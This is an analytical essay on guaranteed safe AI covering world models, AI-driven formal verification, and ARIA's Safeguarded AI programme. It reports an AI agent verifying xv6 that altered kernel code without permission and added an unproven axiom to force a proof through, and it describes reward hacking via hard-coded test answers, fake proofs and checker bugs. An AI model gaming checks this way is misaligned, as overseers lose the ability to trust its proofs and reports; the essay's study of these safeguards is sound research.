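Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees about physical systems, at least in the near term. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50 percent to 40 percent.

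He thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a whole body for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs measurements to start from. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at the same detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

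Nora Ammann, who now leads the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 49. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it covers everything the real system can do and possibly things it can't. It does not need complete measurements of the starting conditions.

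The machine that moves along a line shows how much modelling error a proof can tolerate. The network and the wind together could move it at most 0.9 from the centre, and the limit was 1. Suppose engineers discover that the motor's push can be wrong by up to 0.05. They can add this to the allowance for wind without finding out why the motor is inaccurate, and the machine still stays within 0.95. But if the errors add up to more than 0.1, the proof no longer works, and somebody has to build a better model or restrict the network further.

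So Dickson's figures about cells and brains matter only where nobody can find a cruder limit that is still useful. For a new virus, "between zero and eight billion people will die" is a sound overapproximation, but it does not help anyone decide whether to release the virus. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted but does not believe its core claims. He thinks this problem is general, and in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

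Ammann's main example doesn't settle whether a world model must match the AI it checks. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be good enough for a task, but Ammann notes that nobody had proved a limit on this model's error.

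Steve Omohundro gave a better answer for DNA synthesis, in which a safety board lists the permitted sequences and a gatekeeper stops the synthesis machine from making anything else. The gatekeeper only compares sequences, so it needs no knowledge of disease. Omohundro says he was not proposing that a machine judge which sequences are safe, although the 2024 paper's system for screening DNA orders would do so. The list is much easier to enforce, but a biologist with a new sequence has to wait for the board to approve it.

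Dickson's remaining worry, which also applies to the list, is that buyers can check a proof about a DNA machine but can't easily tell whether the machine on their bench is the one the proof describes. It may have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. He concludes that such guarantees would require intensive, continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro would reduce this problem with hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. These are serious burdens, but they don't depend on how sophisticated the AI's world model is.

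The 2024 paper also argues more generally that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but a mistaken assumption does more damage if people relax other precautions because they think they have a guarantee. The paper adds that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. That shows that the AI could have such a model, but not that people could read it.

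### How model errors add up

Vinayak Pathak, commenting on the 2024 paper, asked what a guarantee is worth if the real world departs from the model. The paper gives a simple formula for this. Suppose developers have proved that an AI meets its specification for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. Then the AI meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

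(1 − e)ⁿ.

The proof applies as long as the model has been right at every step. The chance of this is at least 1 − e after one step, at least (1 − e)² after two, and so on. The AI may be safer than the formula suggests, because a mistake in the model doesn't always lead to harm.

If e is one in a million, the guarantee is about 99 percent for 10,000 steps but only 37 percent for a million. At one step a second, 10,000 steps take less than three hours and a million take eleven and a half days. Keeping the guarantee at 99 percent for a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 100 million. An agent that works a hundred times as long therefore needs a model that is wrong about a hundredth as often for the same guarantee, even if the agent is no smarter.

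Developers also have to find out what e is. Skalse suggests estimating how often a learned model of the rules of chess is wrong by testing it on a random sample of positions and moves. If it made no mistakes in three million tests, they could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate was below one in a million. They could then prove that, according to the learned rules, a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. This proof would be much stronger evidence than having people play against the program, because people might overlook a winning strategy.

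But the test covers only situations like the ones in the sample. Skalse acknowledges that the chess program might target the model's errors, much as an agent might exploit a guardrail's mistakes. The error rate therefore depends on the AI as well as the model, and it may rise as the AI gets better at searching. This version of Greenblatt's objection remains even when the model covers only a few variables. A sound overapproximation avoids the problem because it leaves no false limits for the AI to exploit, but random tests can't establish that a model is sound.

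A guarantee therefore requires more than good predictions. Researchers at the University of York make a similar point about the learned world models used in robots and self-driving cars. These models have significantly improved prediction and planning, but safety-critical uses also require explicit assumptions, limits on where the system may operate, and evidence that the system is safe.

The effect of a small error also depends on the system. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate allow only ten more days of useful prediction. In the line example, the network keeps pushing the machine back towards the centre, so small errors do not build up. People can sometimes choose a system in which errors stay small, for instance by adding a controller that corrects deviations, and then a crude model is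 enough.

Ammann suggests proving safety for a short period at a time. In one design, an advanced controller may do anything as long as a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety afterward. The verifier then has to look only a few steps ahead. Shortening the periods makes each proof easier, but it doesn't by itself stop risk from accumulating across them. A hundred consecutive periods with a 99 percent guarantee each give an overall guarantee of about 37 percent.

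The improvement has to come from noticing mistakes. A monitor can compare what happens with what the model allowed, and switch to the backup controller if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" if people really believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't. However, monitoring helps only if there is time to act on the warning. There would be time if a data centre's water began to overheat, but a virus can't be taken back once it has been released.

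### Which tasks need a model as capable as the AI

The table sorts the main examples by what the world model has to cover.

| Task | What the world model has to cover | Can it be much simpler than the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a cooling plant or a power grid | Physical limits and the largest disturbances | Yes |
| Translating a program into another language | The two languages, the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do | Yes |
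| Keeping an AI inside a secure container | The container's software and hardware, and the ways to attack it | Yes, if people can verify the container |
| Making DNA from an approved list | The list and the machine | Yes, but the machine can't make anything new |
| Running any useful code on an ordinary computer | Every flaw that the code might exploit | Probably not, unless people replace the computer's software with verified software |
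| Designing new drugs | The relevant parts of the human body | Perhaps, but nobody has shown how |
| Judging whether a new virus is dangerous | How the virus affects cells, bodies and populations | Probably not |
| Advising or persuading people | What people will believe and do | Probably not |

In the first four cases, people designed most of the surroundings or can limit what the AI can affect. They can write the model once and keep it when a stronger AI arrives, as long as the AI doesn't gain new ways to act. Sutton's argument has little force here, because the AI can keep improving at the task while the model stays the same. In the last three cases, the model has to contain knowledge that scientists are still acquiring, and a better AI will think of drugs, viruses and arguments that the old model did not account for. People would have to keep extending the model, which is the pattern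 Sutton describes.

Roger's example falls between these groups because people could change the computer. The world model needs to cover flaws that nobody has found if the machine is ordinary, but only the hardware and the rules that the software provably follows if the software is fully verified. Replacing the software might be expensive, but the cost would not depend on how smart the AI is.

Developers can make other tasks easier to check by narrowing what the AI may do, as with Omohundro's list and Dalrymple's mask factory, but a narrower system is worth less to its owner. They can narrow an AI that negotiates, teaches or gives medical advice only to a limited extent, because customers are paying for its influence on what people believe and do.

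## Whether verification improves with compute

A world model that stays the same while the AI improves is useful only if someone can prove things with it. For decades, experts wrote proofs about programs by hand, and few programs were worth the expense. If proofs still depended on those experts, guaranteed safe AI would fall further behind with each generation of AI, as Sutton would predict. Its supporters answer that search and learning can find proofs too, so verification should also improve with computation.

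### Proof search as a general method

A formal proof is a string of symbols, so a program could in principle find one by trying every string. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but the time to check each one grows only linearly. Finding a proof is therefore like playing Go, where a player faces an enormous number of options but a simple program can tell who has won.

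DeepMind used this resemblance in AlphaProof, a 2024 system that combined a language model with AlphaZero's method of training. Its training loop worked roughly like this:

1. A language model translates a large collection of mathematics problems into formal statements in Lean.
2. A second network reads a statement and proposes possible next steps, such as a proof by induction, and a search follows the most promising ones.
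3. Lean carries out each step and returns either an error or a list of what remains to be proved.
4. When nothing remains, Lean's kernel, the small program that has the final decision, checks the whole proof.
5. Training adjusts the network to favour steps that led to accepted proofs, and the improved network tries the unsolved problems again.

Nobody has to grade the network's work or teach it mathematical strategy. Mistranslated problems do little harm during training, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is still a good example of how to prove something.

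An exact check also lets developers turn extra computation into reliable answers. Suppose a model writes a correct program with a valid proof once in every 1,000 attempts. A thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one, and 5,000 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance. The checker rejects all the failures. If developers instead use tests that one in 100 wrong programs passes, about ten wrong programs will pass the tests for every correct one, and more attempts won't improve that ratio.

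A network can learn from its own proofs only if it finds some. A game of Go always has a winner, even between weak players, but attempts to prove statements far beyond the network's ability all fail. Developers therefore need problems of graded difficulty. A failed search for a proof also doesn't show that a statement is false or that a system is unsafe.

### From known theorems to open problems

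Early systems proved theorems that people had already proved. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 2020 OpenAI system that proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, and a 2022 system from Meta that proved 82.6 percent. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report in *A benchmark for vericoding* that the best score on MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, rose from about 50 percent in mid-2024 to 99.6 percent in August 2025.

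In 2026 AI moved on to problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45 percent of them came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given.

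Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to

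n × log log n / √(log n),

which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Lean checked the proof for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. In November a mathematician published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), says that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that AI would ever find long formal proofs, but that is no longer a good objection to guaranteed safe AI. Software is still a better guide than mathematics to what the agenda needs, because a safety proof usually has to cover a large, untidy system instead of a single elegant statement.

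### Verified software

Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove them correct, which they call "vericoding". One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs, but the model can use any method. If the checker rejects the program or its proof, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

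Off-the-shelf models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that fill in routine steps, while Lean usually needs a more detailed proof. The three sets of tasks also differ, so the gap isn't only due to the languages. On tasks where the model only had to get an existing Dafny program verified, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

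These were mostly small programs, and many of the tasks involved only one function. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) criticizes earlier Dafny benchmarks for the same reason, since some contain textbook exercises averaging 19 lines of code. In 2025, a critic could reasonably say that no such result showed AI could verify a real system.

seL4, an operating-system kernel, is the usual example of a real verified system. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps running programs from interfering with one another, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had proved seL4's C code correct relative to a formal specification. The work took about 20 person-years, nine of them spent on general tools and libraries. Ammann notes that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security experts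 on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but that the effort of proof "has historically scaled poorly with system size".

In 2026 Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two researchers at MIT, used AI agents (Claude Code) to verify a kernel of similar length in 102 days. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they proved properties of the kernel, xv6, a small Unix-like system used in teaching.

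| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of program | 23 | 240 |
| Time | About 20 person-years | 102 days for two researchers |

Even if both researchers worked on xv6 every day, they spent less than seven months of combined time on it, compared with 20 years for seL4. The xv6 proof is about ten times as long per line of program as seL4's, but its length matters less than it would have in 2009 because nobody has to read it. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checks it.

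The comparison still makes AI look better than it should. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on formal models and proof methods that others had spent years developing, and the table leaves out the cost of running the agents. They also gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. The two kernels' proofs also cover different things. The xv6 proof covers power failures and several processors running at once, and it applies to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But it doesn't show that one process can't leak information to another, which seL4's later proofs address, as *PROMISE* (2026) describes.

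The verification found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel. It also found a bug in the official formal model of the processor, which served as part of the world model. Although xv6 wasn't designed to be easy to verify, the researchers changed little in it apart from fixing the bugs. This partly answers the worry that only programs written with a proof in mind can be verified.

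General models also seem to be replacing more specialised provers. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* tested two reasoning models on a theorem from seL4, and neither could correctly use a proof command specific to that project. The paper proposed using a fine-tuned model plus hand-written rules for repairing its mistakes. Six months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich reported verifying a whole kernel with a general coding agent. The two projects used different proof checkers, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the bitter lesson seems to favour verification here.

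The UK's Safeguarded AI programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for its verification tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published by ARIA, the agency that runs the programme, Dalrymple says he cancelled the plan because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities "by default". Ammann reports that £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools instead.

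### Cheating a test and cheating a proof

Dalrymple also argues that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to "reward hack", meaning to earn a high score without doing what the designers wanted. If a program that should add numbers is tested only on 2 + 2 and 3 + 5, it can pass by storing the answers 4 and 8. A proof that the program adds correctly has to cover every pair of numbers, so storing answers doesn't help. Bursuc and colleagues kept their unit tests hidden from the models to prevent them from passing this way.

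Models do produce fake proofs, but these are usually easy to detect. Lean's "sorry" command lets a programmer leave a proof unfinished, and Verus lets a programmer assume something without proving it. A model can "prove" any statement by assuming something false. Bursuc and colleagues searched each answer for such tricks before accepting it.

An agent working on xv6 tried something similar when it could not prove that a newly allocated file record was safe from interference by other processes. On one attempt it changed the kernel's code to make the proof work, but the researchers noticed because it had no permission to alter the official version. On another it added a new axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, but an automatic report listing every axiom behind the main theorem exposed the addition. Neither safeguard required anyone to follow the agent's reasoning. The agent had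 been stuck because of a real bug elsewhere in the kernel, and it could complete the proof once the researchers had fixed the bug.

However, the checker itself can have bugs. If Lean's kernel accepted a proof of a false statement, an AI could use the bug to prove that anything was safe. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), AI agents became good at finding such bugs in 2026. So far the danger seems mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

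AI also helped repair the weakness. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new checker called con-leche and proved that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Mathematicians then used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche could still go wrong if there were a bug in the compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and prove that the translation follows the same procedure. A wrong proof would have to exploit two unrelated bugs to pass both versions.

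The checkers are also fast. Con-leche takes about 100 seconds on an eight-thread machine to check Mathlib, Lean's main library, which has 2.5 million lines. But AI-written proofs are getting much longer than that. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. According to Xena, compiling Anthropic's proof at home failed for lack of memory and succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura says that independent checkers can't yet handle projects of this size, but the remedies he proposes, such as rechecking only what has changed, are ordinary engineering.

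### Errors in the specification

Even a perfect checker can't detect when a specification fails to capture what people want. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and this is easy to prove. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their benchmark that allowed trivial solutions. Some were incomplete when people wrote them, and others lost a requirement when a language model translated them from another language.

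The main theorem about xv6 has a gap of this kind, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem limits what the computer may print, but a computer that never printed anything would still satisfy it. The researchers ran the system to confirm that it does produce output, which the 1.6 million lines of proof don't establish.

Mathematicians face the same problem with theorems. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when all the numbers are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. An expert would notice this mistake in a two-line statement. But the best available statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them could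 change its meaning.

A proof can also be correct but prove less than readers expect. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily have been misled. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows another way to misread a proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirms that the Lean statement expresses the intended result for the weaker bound. He also calculates that the algorithm behind the main theorem tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the proof is valid but establishes the wrong property for anyone who wants to solve real puzzles faster.

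A formal proof can sometimes be evidence that the statement it proves was formalized correctly. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. But if a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would probably have been false and the proof would have failed. The author therefore considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are correct.

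This reasoning is much less helpful for safety. A safety specification that omits a kind of harm is usually easier to meet, so the proof succeeds and nobody is warned about the omission. The checker accepts any valid proof, even if the statement proved isn't the one people intended. Training can tolerate this because a correct proof of a mistranslated problem is still useful to learn from, but deployment can't because safety there depends on proving the intended statement.

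More computation can help people find these omissions. An AI can search for a program that meets the specification but does something absurd, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. Bursuc and colleagues also had a language model compare each translated specification with the original. But whether a strange result is harmful depends on what people want, so no exact checker can settle it, and the AI that looks for gaps may miss the same ones as the AI that wrote the specification. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system both translates a problem into Lean and proves it. A separate checker verifies every step of the proof, but not whether the translation was faithful.

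People still have to read the specification, and they do it slowly. More than a month after OpenAI released its papers, Xena reported that for many of them, nobody had systematically checked whether the Lean statements matched the theorems in the text. These were some of the most exciting results in mathematics, and anyone could have checked them. Fewer people would probably volunteer to check a company's internal safety specification.

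### Proofs about neural networks

Large neural networks are the hardest systems to verify directly, and extra computation helps much less with them. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. To prove something about a range of inputs, a verifier may have to consider both cases for every unit whose input could be negative or positive within that range. Each such unit can double the number of combinations, so in the worst case, doubling the computation lets the verifier handle only one more unit. Ten units give up to 1,024 combinations, and 100 give up to about 10³⁰.

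Practical tools avoid most of this work by calculating a range that is guaranteed to contain each unit's output. The ranges are often too wide, and the excess can grow from layer to layer until the result is useless. In 2022 an annual competition for such tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The task was to prove that slightly changing some of a picture's pixels could not change the network's answer. Such a proof covers only one picture and slightly changed versions of it, and does not show that the original answer was right.

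The largest openly released language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The properties people care about in language models are also harder to specify than a limit on how much a pixel changes. For example, there is no agreed formula for whether a sentence helps somebody make a weapon. Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model at once, as Ladner and Althoff found.

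Critics are therefore right that formal verification has not kept up with neural networks. This is a serious problem for any plan that needs a proof about everything a frontier model might do, but much less so for the version of guaranteed safe AI that requires proofs only about what the model produces. A more capable model may produce more complicated designs, but it is also better at finding proofs about them, and the proof checker doesn't have to become more intelligent.

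The cost of the proofs could still defeat this version. If a program ten times as long needs a proof ten times as long, verification adds a constant share to the cost of software, and that share should fall as provers improve. If every part of the program can interact with every other part, the proof might have to be a hundred times as long, and verified software would become more expensive relative to unverified software as systems grew. Engineers can limit this by dividing a program into parts with contracts, as in the data-centre example, but someone then has to choose the divisions. One kernel of 6,657 lines is not enough evidence to tell which pattern will hold for programs of several million lines, the size of much of the software companies would most want to verify.

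## Whether competition leaves room for structured designs

Even if proofs become easy to produce, a company that waits for them may lose customers to one that doesn't. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 partly to show that companies can use proofs without losing out in this way. Within two years the agency had dropped most of the work that could have shown this, and both critics and defenders of structured designs can cite the outcome in their favour.

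### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, proposed a "gatekeeper" in his original thesis, an AI-based system that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits. Developers would adapt a leading general model into three versions. The first would help experts write a world model and a safety specification, the second would search for proofs, and the third would be the agent itself, trained until the second could prove it safe.

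Dalrymple quoted Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* to explain why people could not write down a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world and how they relate. The programme would therefore build only a general language for mathematical models, and AI systems supervised by experts would use it to describe a power grid or an epidemic.

Dalrymple also expected the objection about competition, and meant the machine-learning work to answer people who think provably safe AI would not be economically competitive. A team would train a controller for a complex simulated system, prove a limit on its risk, and show that it performed better than controllers without a proof. Other teams would get an organisation to keep using a gatekeeper in its everyday work, to answer people who think companies would buy ordinary AI anyway.

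In June 2025, ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million award to do the machine-learning work. The winner had to be a UK non-profit with excellent security and had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. Applicants had to forecast their progress over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. The competition ended without a winner because of those improvements. In November, Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

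By late 2026, the tools were the only large part of the plan still in place, as Ammann's 2026 thesis and ARIA's account of the programme show.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models, specifications and proofs, for experts working with AI | More money and a wider scope, with AI agents as the main users |
| Machine learning | Leading models fine-tuned for the gatekeeper, under the £18 million award | Cancelled, because general models should supply the abilities |
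| Applications | Power grids, supply chains, clinical trials or phone networks | Eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices |
| International aim | A consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers | Stronger defences, because a timely consensus looks less likely |

ARIA had another reason for turning to cybersecurity. It had planned the original applications on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and it says AI progress has proved this assumption wrong. A gatekeeper offers no protection against an attacker who uses a model without one.

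### Two readings of the change

A critic can call this an unusually fast case of the bitter lesson. Five months after ARIA asked for bids to build specialised abilities, its programme director, Dalrymple, thought general models would soon have them anyway. He acted on a forecast, and no specialised system lost to a general one. But the forecast has held up fairly well. Less than a year later, two researchers used a general coding agent to verify a whole operating-system kernel.

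Defenders can reply that general models replaced only the part of the design that was always going to be learned. The original thesis was already to build on the leading models, so better models helped it. The modelling language and proof checker got more money because demand for them had grown. Ammann writes that AI agents produce more software in an hour than a human team used to write in months, and that people's ability to check it has not kept up.

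Competition between AI companies might even improve the tools' results. Dalrymple points out that these companies want difficult new tasks for training, and a proof checker grades such tasks reliably. ARIA will release the tools openly. If companies train their models on the tools, the next models should be better at using them, at no cost to ARIA.

The defenders' reading seems more accurate about the technology, but it leaves out that the cancelled machine-learning work included the one planned test of whether a provably safe controller could outperform ordinary ones. ARIA also cancelled the funding round for full deployments, although a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains is still developing its system with industrial partners. The programme therefore provides little evidence about whether provably safe AI can compete. The cybersecurity projects will test a narrower question, whether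 AI can produce proofs about software and hardware that people already want.

The tools ARIA is building in 2026 are also optional for developers, whereas in 2024 Dalrymple wanted a gate that all sufficiently powerful AI would have to pass through. Optional tools are much easier to reconcile with competition, because a company with a verified firewall is safer even if none of its rivals has one. But they do not restrain a developer who prefers to do without proofs.

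### Why Dalrymple gave up on an agreement

The gatekeeper plan could prevent a catastrophe only if everyone with enough computing power followed it or something equivalent. The 2024 thesis used a simple game to work out when two rival powers might agree to do so. Each power chooses between ordinary AI and AI restricted to uses with a safety guarantee. The restriction lasts T years, until the world has good enough defences to lift it, and in that time restricted AI earns only a fraction, a, of what ordinary AI would. The share of AI's total value that a restricted power keeps is then

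γᵀ + a(1 − γᵀ),

where γ is how much an investor values a pound next year compared with a pound today. At the thesis's interest rate of 5.33 percent, income that arrives after the first ten years accounts for 59 percent of the total value. If the restriction lasts ten years and restricted AI earns 17 percent as much as ordinary AI, the power keeps 66 percent. Dalrymple thought that most people in 2024 expected something more like 30 years and 3 percent, which would leave only 23 percent. Most of this difference comes from the length of the restriction.

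Whether keeping 66 percent is attractive depends on how dangerous ordinary AI is. Suppose that restricted AI never causes a catastrophe and that a power using ordinary AI always beats one using restricted AI. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0.5, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both powers. If both use ordinary AI, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average result for one power.

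| Chance that ordinary AI causes a catastrophe | Both accept the restriction | Only the rival accepts | Only this power accepts | Neither accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

At 50 percent, each power does best by accepting the restriction if it trusts the other to accept it too. At 20 percent, whatever its rival does, each gains by refusing, but both would be better off if both accepted, so they would need an enforceable agreement. At 5 percent, both would rather race than accept even an agreement that nobody breaks.

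Dalrymple described much the same change to The Cognitive Revolution in 2026. He still thought his plan was technically feasible, at least where people can reliably audit the specification, but no longer politically feasible. He said it would be easy to agree not to build dangerous AI if everyone put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent or more. But he thought the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024, and that some players would now rather race than have everyone slow down. His own estimate of the risk had dropped from over 70 percent in 2022 to below 5 percent.

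He also argued that a slowdown is ruled out by China's effort to make its own version of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. He thought this was true whether or not the effort succeeds, because Chinese leaders have good enough reason to think it will, and a country that expects to make its own chips has less to fear from breaking an agreement. Cheating would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test, which leaves traces in the ground or the air, because a government can hide a data centre under a mountain.

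Dalrymple now says that his schedule of five to ten years was too slow, because the method would need to be ready already. Many people had thought that schedule absurdly fast, and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of Conjecture, had guessed 30 to 60 years.

People who think the risk is still high have reason to resist this argument. Dalrymple bases his optimism partly on long conversations with AI models that seemed wise to him, and he admits that he can't pass this evidence on. A September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), took almost the opposite view. Its signatories, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports, said the summer's incidents had made clear that the most advanced systems pose substantial catastrophic risks. If governments came to agree, the game would move back towards the top row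 of the table. Dalrymple accepts that a serious warning could have this effect, though he thinks one is unlikely.

Dalrymple now expects a large number of well-behaved AIs to defend against the dangerous ones, using ARIA's tools to prove things to each other. He thinks the market will help produce these well-behaved AIs, because misaligned products don't sell. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him, could not see how this would happen in a race between two military powers. Dalrymple conceded that military projects will create very dangerous AIs, and he counts this as part of his remaining 5 percent.

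### What a restriction to 5 to 12 percent of GDP would cost

Dalrymple's estimate that 5 to 12 percent of GDP comes from tasks with unique answers has very different implications for a firm and for a state. A firm can choose separately for each task, using a boxed AI to design a mask and ordinary AI to write its advertising, so it gives up very little.

A country that allowed only boxed AI would give up most of AI's economic benefit. In an economy of £3 trillion, the tasks that qualify for boxed AI would be worth £150 billion to £360 billion a year. If AI doubled the output of every task it worked on, GDP would double in a country without restrictions but rise by only 5 to 12 percent in the restricted one. Dalrymple calls this a lot of money but far less than unrestricted AI could bring.

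Even this small market might have been enough for an agreement. According to the 2024 thesis, restricted AI would need to earn more than 5 percent of what ordinary AI could. If 5 to 12 percent of GDP is used as a rough stand-in for that share, a power that accepted a ten-year restriction would keep 62 to 64 percent of AI's total value, nearly as much as in Dalrymple's hopeful case. With a 30-year restriction, it would keep only 25 to 31 percent. On these figures, the time required and the belief that AI is fairly safe hurt the plan more than the small market did.

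Dalrymple gave this rough estimate in conversation, and others would put it much higher or lower. Tegmark and Omohundro expect provable systems to bring benefits throughout society. Greenblatt and Roger doubted that formal methods could protect even an ordinary computer while staying competitive, which suggests a much smaller figure.

A company that sold only provably safe AI would also have to win customers. Dalrymple says business customers all choose the best option, so a small lead brings a huge market share. This agrees with Leike's view that even a 10 percent loss of performance might be prohibitive. The company would do best with products where the guarantee is much of what the customer is paying for. In November 2025, after ARIA had changed course, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was such a product, a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic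 control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

### Hardware that refuses to run unproved code

A law could change what competition rewards by keeping unverified systems out of the market. Tegmark and Omohundro propose the strictest version, a single global standard requiring makers of powerful hardware to ensure that their chips run only code that comes with a proof of safety. They compare this to drug approval, except that the chip itself would enforce the rule. They argue that companies spend heavily on clinical trials because regulators demand evidence, and that a similar rule for AI would bring massive investment in safety.

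This would clearly favour verifiable designs. A company would have nowhere to run a model it couldn't prove safe, however capable, so companies would compete to build the best AI that they could prove safe. But the comparison with drugs only partly supports the proposal. Drug companies submit statistical evidence from trials, and regulators approve many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. If regulators had required a proof that each drug was safe, they would probably have approved very few.

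Like Dalrymple's agreement, the proposal depends on controlling who makes advanced chips. A country that built its own chips could leave out the check, and its AI companies could then use designs that everyone else had banned.

### Certification in aviation

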